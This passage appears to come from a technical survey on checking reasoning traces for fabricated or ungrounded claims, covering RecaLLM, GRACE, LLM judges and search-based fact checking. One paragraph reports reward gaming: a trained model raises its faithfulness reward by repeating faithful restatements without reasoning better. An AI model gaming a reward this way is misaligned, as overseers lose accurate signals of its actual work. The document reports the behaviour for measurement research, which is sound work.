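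Every correct repetition is grounded, but it shows only that the model can copy. If the Orchard Clinic trace began by repeating the memo's three sentences, it would have eleven factual claims instead of eight. The share copied or recalled from a source would rise from three of eight (38%) to six of eleven (55%), and the fabrication rate would fall from 25% to 18%, even though the recalled and invented claims were the same as before. Among the claims the model did not copy, the fabrication rate would stay at two of six. *Copied* claims therefore need their own count. For a similar reason, *Thinking to Recall* removes restated question facts before counting recalled facts.

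The copies are still worth recording because repeating the question may help a model reason, even though it isn't evidence of what the model remembers. Hao and colleagues inserted an echo of the question into traces that had ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points for two reasoning models but didn't improve for a model without reasoning training.

### Copying gets harder after reasoning

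Repeating a question at the start of a trace is easy, but a model may also need a detail from the middle of a long document after a page of its own working. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested this with lists of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens that pair numbers (keys) with random strings (values). In the direct version, the prompt gives a key and the model must return its value. In the other version, the prompt contains a maths problem whose solution is the key, so the model has to reason before it can look up the value.

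Whitecross and Rahimi tested five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one with its thinking mode both on and off. The models solved the maths problems reliably at every length, but all of them did much worse at finding the value afterwards. The researchers call this being *lost in thought*.

A follow-up tested whether the models had merely lost track of what to look up. For each model and length, Whitecross and Rahimi took 200 cases in which the model had solved the maths problem. They cut each trace where the model began to look for the value, then inserted a short text with the correct key and the exact characters that come before the value in the list, so the model only had to copy the value.

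| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after a maths problem | After a maths problem, with key and prefix supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6 / 25.5 | 27.1 / 2.2 | 40.7 / 7.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 / 15.8 | 32.0 / 2.0 | 32.8 / 5.7 |
| ProLong-8B-512K | 79.5 / 30.3 | 7.7 / 0.0 | 22.2 / 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.1 / 33.8 | 33.0 / 11.9 | 37.7 / 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 / 43.2 | 47.6 / 8.8 | 53.2 / 16.2 |
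| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 / 37.0 | 53.4 / 14.9 | 52.5 / 17.9 |

*Percentage of correct values, as Whitecross and Rahimi report them. The first number in each cell is the average for lists of 4K to 32K tokens, and the second is for 64K to 128K.*

The extra help recovered only part of the loss. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out the key 2880, listed more than 250 keys, and gave the wrong value, "aNdVypRo8F". It gave the same value when the key and prefix were supplied. An annotator would label that claim fabricated because it contradicts the list, even though the model had the right row to copy from and had correctly identified its key.

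Whitecross and Rahimi hypothesize that the model's reasoning distracts it because the reasoning is full of text related to the task. Some of the drop in R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a simpler cause. On the shorter lists, the model tried to look up a value in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the maths problem.

### RecaLLM: forcing the model to copy exactly

Their remedy adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one that opens a *recall span* and one that closes it. Outside a span the model writes freely. Inside one, it can only copy. If c is all the text so far and r is what the model has already written in the span, the permitted next tokens are:

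A(c, r) = every token v such that r followed by v occurs somewhere in c

The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, except the closing token. With the Orchard Clinic memo as the context, a span that starts "Lena Ortiz" can only continue with "has" or end, so the model cannot write "Lena Ortiz served as deputy director" in that span. The model still determines when to open a span and which passage to copy.

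To teach this, Whitecross and Rahimi started with 1,795 traces in which GPT-5.2 had replaced references to the context with exact quotations. GPT-5.2 was instructed to make each quotation identify its subject, so it had to quote a value together with its key. A value alone could be copied exactly but from the wrong row. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score, on 20,000 tasks of ten kinds, none longer than about 10,000 tokens.

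The score depends on the format, the answer and the quality of the recalled evidence. For the evidence, a program compares the position of each recall span with the position of the passage known to be relevant:

F1 = 2 × (characters in both) / (characters in the passage + characters in the span)

If the relevant passage is "Orchard Clinic opened in 1998" (29 characters) and the model recalls "opened in 1998" (14 characters), F1 is 28/43, or 0.65. For ordinary questions, an F1 of 0.4 or higher earns full credit, so that copying whole passages earns nothing extra. Questions that involve looking up a value require 0.9. Recalling too many spans, or very short ones, reduces the credit. Another part of the score multiplies answer quality by evidence quality, which favours attempts that do well on both.

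Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on lookups after a maths problem from 23.0% to 97.6% at the shorter lengths, and from 7.5% to 86.3% at the longer ones. The training tasks included this kind of lookup, so these gains are weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks. Two outside benchmarks for long contexts provide better evidence. The model's average rose from 81.8 to 92.8 on RULER and from 37.4 to 53.5 on HELMET. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B made similar gains on HELMET overall, but its summarising score fell from 39.2 to 31.0.

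Whitecross and Rahimi also trained versions of the Qwen model with one component removed.

| Version | Direct lookup | Lookup after a maths problem | Questions needing one passage | Questions needing several passages | Average of all ten task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RecaLLM | 96.7 | 92.8 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 71.3 |
| No reward for recalling the right evidence | 94.8 | 88.6 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
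| No restriction on tokens inside spans | 89.5 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 69.4 |

The restriction helps most when one wrong character makes the answer wrong. Even without it, the trained model scored 72.1 on lookups after a maths problem, far above the original model, so most of that improvement came from training. The restriction hurt performance on ordinary questions, perhaps because a model that can paraphrase its evidence can combine it more freely.

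### What an exact copy leaves open

A recall span shows that some text occurs in the context, but that text may be irrelevant to the claim beside it. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. One claim advised a patient to start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, and its quotation contained the aspirin recommendation but no start date. Most such gaps arose because the quotation left out supporting text, not because the model invented details. When an LLM judge searched everything the model had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. An annotator should therefore check a claim against the whole source, starting with the quotation the model chose.

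A quotation can also mislead when all its words come from the source. The checker that Zhang and colleagues built accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the right order. Suppose a policy reads "The clinic should not, except in emergencies, admit children." The quotation "The clinic should ... admit children" would pass, even though it reverses the policy's meaning.

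RecaLLM can also copy from the model's own earlier output, which can't serve as a source, so a recall span may be an exact copy of an invented detail. An overlap program that searches the trace as well as the supplied context has the same problem, so it has to record where it found each match.

The lost-in-thought results come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models probably copy much better. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, nearly every quotation was exact, even with a high reasoning setting. But they checked quotations in answers, not in traces, and a sentence of medical prose is easier to copy than a random string from hundreds of similar rows. Marjanović and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to state a historical fact, solve ten competition maths problems and then repeat the fact. In the roughly 35 runs where it stated a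 fact at the start, it repeated the fact correctly nearly 85% of the time. Even this much larger model therefore failed noticeably often, although some failures were incoherent text rather than a wrong fact.

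## Check claims against the documents the model was given

Text matching is enough to check most claims copied from the documents, but models also reword and combine passages and draw conclusions from them. A person or an LLM judge has to check the resulting claims by reading the documents and deciding whether they support each one.

### What the judge needs

The judge should get all the documents, the question, and the whole trace split into numbered claims or steps. If a document is missing, the judge will find no support for a claim that the model correctly took from it. If the question is missing, an accurate restatement of it will look invented. The judge also needs the earlier steps to tell what the pronouns in later ones refer to.

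For each claim, the judge returns a label, the type of error if there is one, and the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that produces most of this output for answers about long documents. The judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no source, gives a short reason, and quotes an excerpt for every supported or contradictory sentence. The prompt tells the judge to choose "unsupported" unless the evidence is indisputable, and to use no world knowledge beyond the trivial. The second rule matters because a judge often has the same outside knowledge as the model it is judging, and may accept a true statement that the documents don't contain.

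The excerpt makes the verdict easier to check. A program can confirm that the excerpt really occurs in the documents, and a person can then read one sentence instead of thirty pages. For the Orchard Clinic memo, the output might look like this, with a false claim about beds added to show a contradiction:

| Claim | Label | Error type | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz took over as director in 2011 | Supported | None | "Lena Ortiz has directed it since 2011." |
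| Ortiz had been deputy director | Unsupported | Detail absent from the memo | None |
| Clinics need a medical director | Unsupported | Outside knowledge | None |
| The clinic has 40 beds | Contradicted | Wrong number | "It has 14 beds." |

The label "unsupported" is provisional. The deputy post is a fabricated detail, while the general statement about clinics is unverifiable until the annotator finds an outside reference.

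The wording of the prompt can change the results a lot. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on about 400 human-labelled answers, 87% of which were accurate. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on each whole answer, it accepted 94% of the inaccurate answers but was still right 85% of the time, because so few answers were inaccurate. With a sentence-by-sentence prompt, it accepted only 32% of the inaccurate answers, although its overall accuracy fell to 81%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with a different prompt from the other two judges. These models date from 2024, but anyone setting up a judge still needs to test the prompt on labelled examples and check missed errors separately from overall accuracy.

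### Treat missing support differently from contradiction

A judge can show that a sentence contradicts the context by citing one passage, but to show that support is missing, it has to read the whole context and has no passage to give a person to check. *eTracer* (2026) has the judge list, for each sentence, the numbers of the context sentences that support it and, in a separate list, the numbers of those that contradict it. If both lists are empty, the context doesn't establish whether the sentence is true. Entries in both lists suggest that the sentence is partly right and needs splitting.

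Missing support counts against a model only if the judge read the same documents as the model. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) describes REVEAL, an early set of human labels for reasoning steps. The researchers retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs after the models had already answered, and found that only 19 of 40 "unsupported" steps they examined were false. A similar limit applies to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026), which judged sentences against stories that models had learned in training but could not see in the prompt.

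### How Pham and colleagues built GRACE

GRACE, the benchmark by Pham and colleagues, avoids this problem because it gives models the documents. Its questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, with irrelevant passages mixed in. It also uses logic questions about short passages, which ReClor takes from American admissions tests and LogiQA from Chinese civil service exams. Many of these logic questions require picking a new fact that would weaken an argument. The passage can't support such a fact, so an automatic filter removed 65% of the ReClor questions and helped remove 52% of those in LogiQA.

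Eight open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters answered the questions, as did GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. All ten were prompted to reason step by step from the references alone and to end each step with a citation, unless the step was a deduction from earlier ones. They produced 160,000 traces with more than 640,000 steps.

Pham and colleagues then derived the error categories from the errors. Qwen3.5-27B read a sample of traces, described what was wrong with each unfaithful step, and gave the step one to three short tags, without working from a list of categories. A program turned more than 30,000 of these critiques into numerical vectors and grouped similar ones, which placed 86% of the critiques in 138 clusters. The researchers merged the clusters by hand. Logic errors had formed one huge cluster, so the researchers ran the procedure again on those errors alone.

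The result was eight categories, four for logic and four for the handling of documents. The logic categories are reversing a condition, misreading an argument, breaking a stated rule and overreaching, as when "almost all" becomes "every". The other four are the ones that matter for grounding:

| Category | What the documents contain | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness violation: a claim that no reference supports | Nothing about where the film director Mario Bava died | Bava died in Rome, because the film is Italian and the only embassy mentioned is there |
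| Contradiction: the opposite of an explicit statement | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Confusion: real information attached to the wrong thing | *Hogeschool* is a Dutch and Belgian term, and the Finnish one is *ammattikorkeakoulu* | Finland uses *hogeschool* |
| Evidence neglect: overlooking information that is present | The Circus Maximus entry gives "Built in Old Kingdom era" | The references don't mention when it was built |

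These categories don't match the label *fabricated* exactly, so the share of unfaithful steps in GRACE is not a fabrication rate. The last three examples fit the label because each states something that the source contradicts, including the false statement about what the references mention. The Bava example is a reasoning error, since the model correctly stated that the references don't give a place of death and then drew a bad inference. The "groundedness violation" category is also mixed. Its largest clusters include one of about 2,700 fabricated facts, one of 1,500 invalid logical leaps and one of 315 facts from outside the documents. This category accounts for 46.2% of the grounding errors in the final test set.

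Because a single model had written the critiques, Pham and colleagues repeated the process with Gemma-4-31B and got the same eight categories. People did the final merging both times, so the match is weaker evidence than a fully automated one would be. The proportions were less stable. When the researchers assigned Gemma's critiques to the original clusters, reversed reasoning made up 13.3% of the logic errors, compared with 25.7% for Qwen's.

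### Labels from judges and labels from people

Three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, then labelled every step of the 160,000 traces. Each model received the context, the question, the whole trace and the four relevant categories, and wrote a short comparison of the step with the context before labelling it. All three agreed on whether a step was faithful for 79.2% of steps, and on the error category for 62.1%. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because related models may make the same mistakes.

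The training set has 6,915 traces on which the judges agreed. The test set has 437 traces with 2,044 steps, chosen mainly because the judges disagreed about them. Two pairs of trained annotators labelled the test set by hand. The members of each pair worked independently, and a fifth person settled their differences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.75 for the category. This is high for such difficult cases and suggests that people can apply the definitions consistently.

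Pham and colleagues scored models against the human labels, and the table gives each model's F1 scores. The middle column averages the two document datasets, and the other two columns cover all four datasets.

| Judge | Finding unfaithful steps, all datasets | Finding unfaithful steps, document datasets | Naming the category, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 79.3 | 72.1 |
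| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 77.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 74.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.9 | 71.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 59.2 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 77.3 | 61.2 |

A judge with an F1 score of 80 might miss one in five unfaithful steps, and one in five of the steps it flags might be faithful. That error rate is too high to trust the label on any single step, though ordinary traces are probably easier to judge. Identifying the type of error is much harder than detecting one, so counts by category need more human checking than a faithful-or-not count. The comparison between judges is also slightly biased against the Qwen and Gemma models. The selection favoured steps on which these models or close relatives had disagreed, and when judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong.

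Training helps a small judge considerably. After training on the GRACE training set, Qwen3-8B found unfaithful steps in the document datasets as well as Gemma-4-31B did, though Gemma has about four times as many parameters.

The list of categories helped too. Without it, Gemma-4-31B's detection score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Some of this gain may come from telling the judge what the annotators counted as an error, since the annotators had learned the same categories. Judging one step at a time, with the earlier steps visible, lowered Gemma's score to 67.3 but raised Qwen's to 75.6, so a researcher has to try both arrangements with the judge they plan to use.

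### How far the GRACE rates apply elsewhere

In the test set, 44.0% of the steps on MuSiQue questions and 49.0% of those on 2WikiMultiHopQA were unfaithful, compared with about 30% on the two logic datasets. These percentages don't measure how often models depart from their documents. In an invented example, judges agree on 800 of 1,000 steps, of which 80 are unfaithful, and disagree on the other 200, of which 100 are unfaithful. The true rate is 18%, but a test set made only of the disputed steps would show 50%.

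The training experiments in the same work give a rough idea of the difference. Automatic judges rated about 78% of the steps that Qwen3-8B wrote before further training as faithful, leaving about 22% unfaithful. In the disputed test set, the five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, averaged 43.7% unfaithful steps. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different mixtures of questions and only the first comes from automatic judges, but it suggests that selection for the test set roughly doubled the unfaithful rate.

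Differences between models are a little more reliable, because the researchers balanced the test set across models. They found that 16.1% of Gemma-4-31B's steps were unfaithful, compared with 58.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. But selecting each model's disputed traces could still distort the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

The 49.5% of traces with an unfaithful step that still reached the right answer include cases where the model corrected itself. In one, a principle defines fraud as selling an item you know to be defective, and a man sells a bicycle "knowing very little about its condition". Qwen3-8B first concluded that the sale fitted the definition, then reversed that conclusion in the next step and answered correctly. GRACE counts the first step as unfaithful. A study that used the *withdrawn* mark could report such cases separately.

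On the document questions, GRACE's traces were also short, with a median of four steps and 127 words after a median of 1,562 words of context. The prompt required citations and prohibited outside information. A model trained to reason at length may write hundreds of lines with guesses, repetitions and reversals, and GRACE offers little evidence about how often those lines are unfaithful or how well a judge would label them. Each step in GRACE is about thirty words long, enough for several claims. The step about IF Brommapojkarna, the club in the airport question, contained two outside facts, one about Bromma and one about the club Malmö FF, but counts as one error.

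### Traces from small reasoning models

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on questions about news articles from the NewsQA dataset. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer was faithful to the article, then judged every sentence of the reasoning trace. It could answer yes, no or neutral, with neutral reserved for remarks such as "Wait, I need to think".

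They also looked for the sentences that mattered most to the answer. They removed sentences one at a time to find the one whose removal made the answer least predictable to the model. They then repeated this for that sentence, working back to the article. The table has separate rows for these key sentences.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers | 67.4% | 92.0% |
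| Traces with no unfaithful sentence | 6.0% | 28.35% |
| Traces with no unfaithful key sentence | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Unfaithful sentences when the answer was right / wrong | 21.0% / 40.6% | 8.3% / 19.7% |
| Unfaithful key sentences when the answer was right / wrong | 19.3% / 35.8% | 7.0% / 18.8% |

Nie and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that unfaithful content is more common in traces than in answers. But those rows compare one short answer with a whole series of sentences, every one of which has to pass. If one sentence in twelve is unfaithful, and failures are independent, a trace of 15 sentences will be entirely faithful only 27% of the time:

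(11/12)¹⁵ ≈ 0.27

This is close to the result for Qwen3-1.7B. Between 80% and 92% of the sentences in its traces were faithful, depending on whether the answer was right, compared with 92% of its answers. For the DeepSeek model, the range was 59% to 79%, compared with 67% of its answers. Most of the large gap between traces and answers therefore comes from counting whole traces rather than sentences. Still, a reader of a full trace from either model will usually find at least one sentence that the judge rejected.

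Key sentences were almost as likely to be unfaithful as the others. Lee and colleagues found that most erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Both findings can be true if most steps in a trace have no connection to the answer, because those steps would then contain most of the errors even if the error rate were the same throughout.

The judge's instructions probably inflated the sentence rates. The judge received only the article and one sentence, without the question or the rest of the trace, so it might reject an accurate restatement of the question or a sentence with an unclear "he". A guess that the model later withdrew could also count as unfaithful. A "no" could mean that the article contradicted the sentence or just didn't support it, so the results don't separate misreadings from additions.

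Annotators labeled 200 responses from the DeepSeek model sentence by sentence and compared their labels with those of HHEM-2.1, a smaller checker used for training. HHEM-2.1 found 83% of the unfaithful content, and 86% of what it flagged was unfaithful. They did not make the same comparison for Qwen3-32B, the judge behind the 6% figure, so its accuracy is unknown.

Nie and colleagues also tested cases where the answer was right but the trace contained an unfaithful sentence. For each case, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions designed to provoke the same mistake, and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. The models gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% and 48.75% of these questions. However, the questions also contained extra distractors and required several facts to answer, and the researchers did not compare them with equally tricky questions unrelated to the unfaithful sentence.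 The test therefore shows that these models are easy to mislead, but not that the original sentence reveals a particular weakness.

### Search agents

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that alternate between thinking, searching and reading, in traces that nobody had selected for difficulty. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each set of retrieved documents with the passage of thinking straight after it. For Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent, it accepted 68.5% of these passages on simple questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 56.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

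The judge also rejected thinking that ignored the documents, so a rejected passage may contain nothing invented. One version of Search-R1 scored only 23.6% on HotpotQA. Zhou and colleagues read its traces and found that it often went straight to the next search without discussing what it had just retrieved. That is a fault in a research assistant, but such passages don't misstate the documents because they make no claims about them. A separate label for ignored evidence would have kept them out of the count of unsupported claims.

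### Rewarding faithful steps

A judge of this kind can also supply a training signal. Pham and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version for the answer alone, and another for both the answer and the share of its steps that a small judge accepted. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of steps that Qwen3.5-27B rated faithful, and the second is the F1 score of the answers to document questions.

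| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 / 17.7 | 63.6 / 39.1 | 74.6 / 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 / 49.1 | 77.7 / 53.8 | 78.7 / 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 / 53.2 | 76.1 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 63.5 |

Rewarding only the answer made the traces of two of the three models less faithful while their answers improved. The step reward reversed this decline without harming the answers, though faithfulness rose only slightly for the larger models. The measurement isn't fully independent, because the small judge was trained on labels that Qwen3.5-27B helped to produce. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect steps that score well with this family of judges.

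The overlap was closer in Zhou and colleagues' study, where the same model supplied the grounding reward and measured the result. They had checked that model against one author's labels on 100 examples, and it agreed on 91 of them. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the grounding score, which measures use of retrieved documents, rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and exact-match accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training, the grounding score reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) also reports that a judge-based reward improved both accuracy and faithfulness, for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters.

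The evidence from Nie and colleagues is more independent, because one model (HHEM-2.1) supplied the reward and another (Qwen3-32B) measured the result. When a trace contained an unfaithful sentence, their method cut the trace there and had the model continue from the faithful part. If the answer was right, the method rewarded each faithful sentence and penalized each unfaithful one. In traces with right answers, unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

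During training, the DeepSeek model also learned to increase its reward without reasoning better. When asked which of two films had the older director, it repeatedly stated who had directed each film and that this "aligns with" the information provided. These sentences are faithful, so adding them lowers the percentage of unfaithful sentences without removing any invented details. Nie and colleagues therefore added penalties for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones and for repeated phrases.

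## Check facts the model recalls from training

Some facts in a trace come from neither the prompt nor a supplied document, such as "I recall that clinics need a medical director" in the Orchard Clinic trace. To label such a claim, the annotator must choose a reference to check it against. A web search covers the widest range of facts. A database covers fewer, but it can be complete, and a calculation can settle claims about numbers or chemical structures. The annotator can also ask the model about the fact in a separate question. Someone still has to know the right answer, but the reply can show whether the model had the fact available when it wrote something false.

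### When a search finds nothing

A search-backed checker is usually a language model that turns a claim into search queries, reads the results and gives a verdict. The verdict is difficult when the search finds nothing relevant. Nobody can read the whole web, so the claim is then *unverifiable*. But if the checker has a complete list, such as a full register of a country's presidents, and a name isn't on it, the claim that this person was president is fabricated.

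Published checkers don't all follow this rule. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that flags a reasoning step as a factual error if the search finds no sources, or finds sources that conflict. The designers wanted to catch as many errors as possible, and a user reviews the flags. In a study of fabrication rates, the tool's criterion would count true but obscure facts as errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an audit of 300 claims in which human annotators could choose "Cannot tell from evidence", a verdict the automatic checkers count as unsupported. The annotators also had to disregard evidence about a different person or thing with the same name, which is easy to mistake for relevant evidence in search results.

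Judges sometimes mark a claim "refuted" when the evidence just doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses a judge to check encyclopedia articles that a model wrote from memory. Human experts who reviewed the judge's verdicts agreed least often with "refuted", because the evidence might only have failed to mention the claim. The judge's instructions warn against this error, and a program changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". The program changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

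The results also depend on which model is the judge. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), three models checked the same scientific claims. Mistral marked 57 contradicted claims as supported, compared with 32 for Llama 3.1 and two for Qwen3. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 more often answered "not enough evidence" when the evidence settled the claim. Both kinds of mistake leave fabrications undetected, but marking a contradicted claim as supported also labels the fabrication as grounded.

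Atmakuru and Goyal, who studied whether models memorise their own false statements during training, had GPT-4.1-mini extract factual claims from traces on trivia questions and compare them with web sources. Across six open models, between 27% and 46% of the sentences in the traces contained a false claim. Rates this high may be accurate for small models answering from memory, but they depend on how GPT-4.1-mini treated claims it couldn't find in the sources.

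### Extract the recalled facts and check each one

*Thinking to Recall* describes a full procedure for this kind of check. Gekhman and colleagues gave models short factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, with no documents to consult. They used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, and collected 100 traces per question. Gemini models then processed each trace in four steps.

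1. *Extract the facts.* A fact is a complete sentence that states something specific and makes sense by itself, such as "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik". Keywords, search plans and interpretations of the question don't count.
2. *Remove restatements.* The model deletes a fact only if the question already contains everything in it. A fact that adds any detail stays.
3. *Remove disclosed answers.* The model deletes statements that link the answer to the question. This step runs once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model actually gave.
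4. *Check each remaining fact separately, using a web search.* The possible verdicts are correct, incorrect, "illegal" for a statement that needs more context to understand, and unknown.

Without the third step, many traces with wrong answers would automatically count as hallucinated, because a wrong answer stated in the trace is itself a false fact. The filter is deliberately narrow and keeps statements that mention the answer without linking it to the question, so a wrong answer could still add some related false facts to the count.

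The first step, extraction, would probably drop invented claims about the user before they reach the checker, because its prompt gives "The user wants to know the author of a paper" as an example of something that isn't a fact.

Under the prompt, the checker should mark a fact "incorrect" if it finds no evidence, and "unknown" only if the evidence is inconclusive. Some facts marked "incorrect" may therefore be true but hard to find online.

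Gekhman and colleagues manually checked ten facts marked correct and ten marked incorrect, and agreed with all twenty verdicts. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate. If only 80% of the "incorrect" verdicts were right, a sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

### How recalled facts help a model answer

With reasoning switched on, the models found correct answers to these questions that they almost never found with it off, even over many attempts. The reason isn't obvious, since most of the questions require one fact and no working out. Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

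One possible reason that reasoning helps recall is that a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the words are. Researchers replaced the real trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model recalled more correct answers with this filler than with reasoning off, but fewer than with its real traces. Making the filler longer eventually helped little more.

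In one case, the question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. It gave the right year, 2018, after a real trace that only restated the question and planned a search. It also did so after filler of the same length, but not after a single short piece of filler.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which the researchers call *factual priming*. To test this, they replaced the trace with the list of extracted facts, leaving out restatements and disclosed answers. Separately, they turned reasoning off and put the list in the prompt. Both versions clearly outperformed controls that used meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full reasoning and needed far less text.

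For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also got the answer right with reasoning off when the prompt contained the extracted facts, even though the researchers had removed the one about the tenth king. When meaningless text replaced those facts, it named the seventh king.

The names of the first nine kings helped the model find the answer, even though they aren't premises of an argument about the tenth and an annotator might reasonably treat them as asides. A false fact could similarly affect an answer even if no later step refers to it, so these results matter for deciding which claims to check.

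### Do false facts go with wrong answers?

Gekhman and colleagues called a trace *clean* if the checker found all its facts correct and *hallucinated* if it found at least one incorrect. They discarded traces with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't settle. The first two columns of figures below pool the remaining traces from all questions. The last three come from a simulation that picks traces by the facts they contain, and are averaged over questions.

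| Dataset | Right answers, clean traces | Right answers, hallucinated traces | Pick any trace | Pick one with facts | Pick one with only correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% | 27.9% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% | 56.9% | 58.4% | 59.8% |

The gaps between clean and hallucinated traces are large, at 15 and 39 percentage points. But questions about obscure people are likely to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so a gap would appear even if the false facts did no harm.

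To account for this, the researchers compared traces within each question. They kept questions with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated traces, and excluded questions where the answers were all right or all wrong. They plotted each question's success rate in hallucinated traces against its rate in clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers took as evidence that hallucinated traces do worse on the same question.

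A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the success rates on the horizontal axis come from as few as ten traces, so they contain a good deal of chance variation, and noise on that axis flattens a fitted line. If false facts had no effect, the expected slope would be:

slope = V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of the true success rates across questions, and N is the variance from sampling a limited number of traces. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, so V is 0.09. For a question with a true rate of 50% and ten clean traces, N is 0.5 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.025. If N were 0.025 for every question, the slope would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.025), or 0.78, even with no real effect. With 50 clean traces per question, it would be 0.95. The observed slopes fall between these values, so they could reflect a real effect, noise, or both.

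A better statistic is the average difference between the two success rates on the same question, because the noise then tends to cancel out. The simulation gives something close to this. Picking a trace with only correct facts (a clean trace), instead of any trace with facts, raised expected accuracy by 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 points on EntityQuestions. Traces with facts include the clean ones, so the difference between clean traces and the rest must be larger. If half the traces with facts were clean on every question, the differences would be 2.2 and 2.8 points.

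The difference would be even larger if hallucinated traces were rare. They were probably common on SimpleQA Verified, because overall accuracy (27.9%) is close to the accuracy of hallucinated traces (26.4%). Most of the 15-point gap probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. But the simulation includes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Choosing a trace can't help on those, so the effect on the remaining questions would be somewhat greater.

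Discarding traces with uncheckable facts also changes which traces the comparison covers. If the checker can't settle one fact in ten, a trace with two facts has an 81% chance of staying in the sample, while a trace with twenty has a 12% chance. The remaining traces are therefore likely to be shorter and about better-documented subjects. The results may not apply to long traces, and the share of hallucinated traces in this sample would be a poor estimate of how often the model fabricates facts.

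In the simulation, selecting clean traces raised accuracy by 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 points on EntityQuestions. About two thirds of the first gain and half of the second came simply from choosing traces that recalled any facts. To use this method in practice, a developer would need to generate many traces and check their facts before answering the user.

### Ask the model again without the trace

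A model that makes a false statement in a trace may still know the right fact. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu and colleagues tested this by asking the question again without the surrounding reasoning. They gave 2,500 problems from a mathematics dataset to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, compared each final answer with the correct one and stopped there if it was right.

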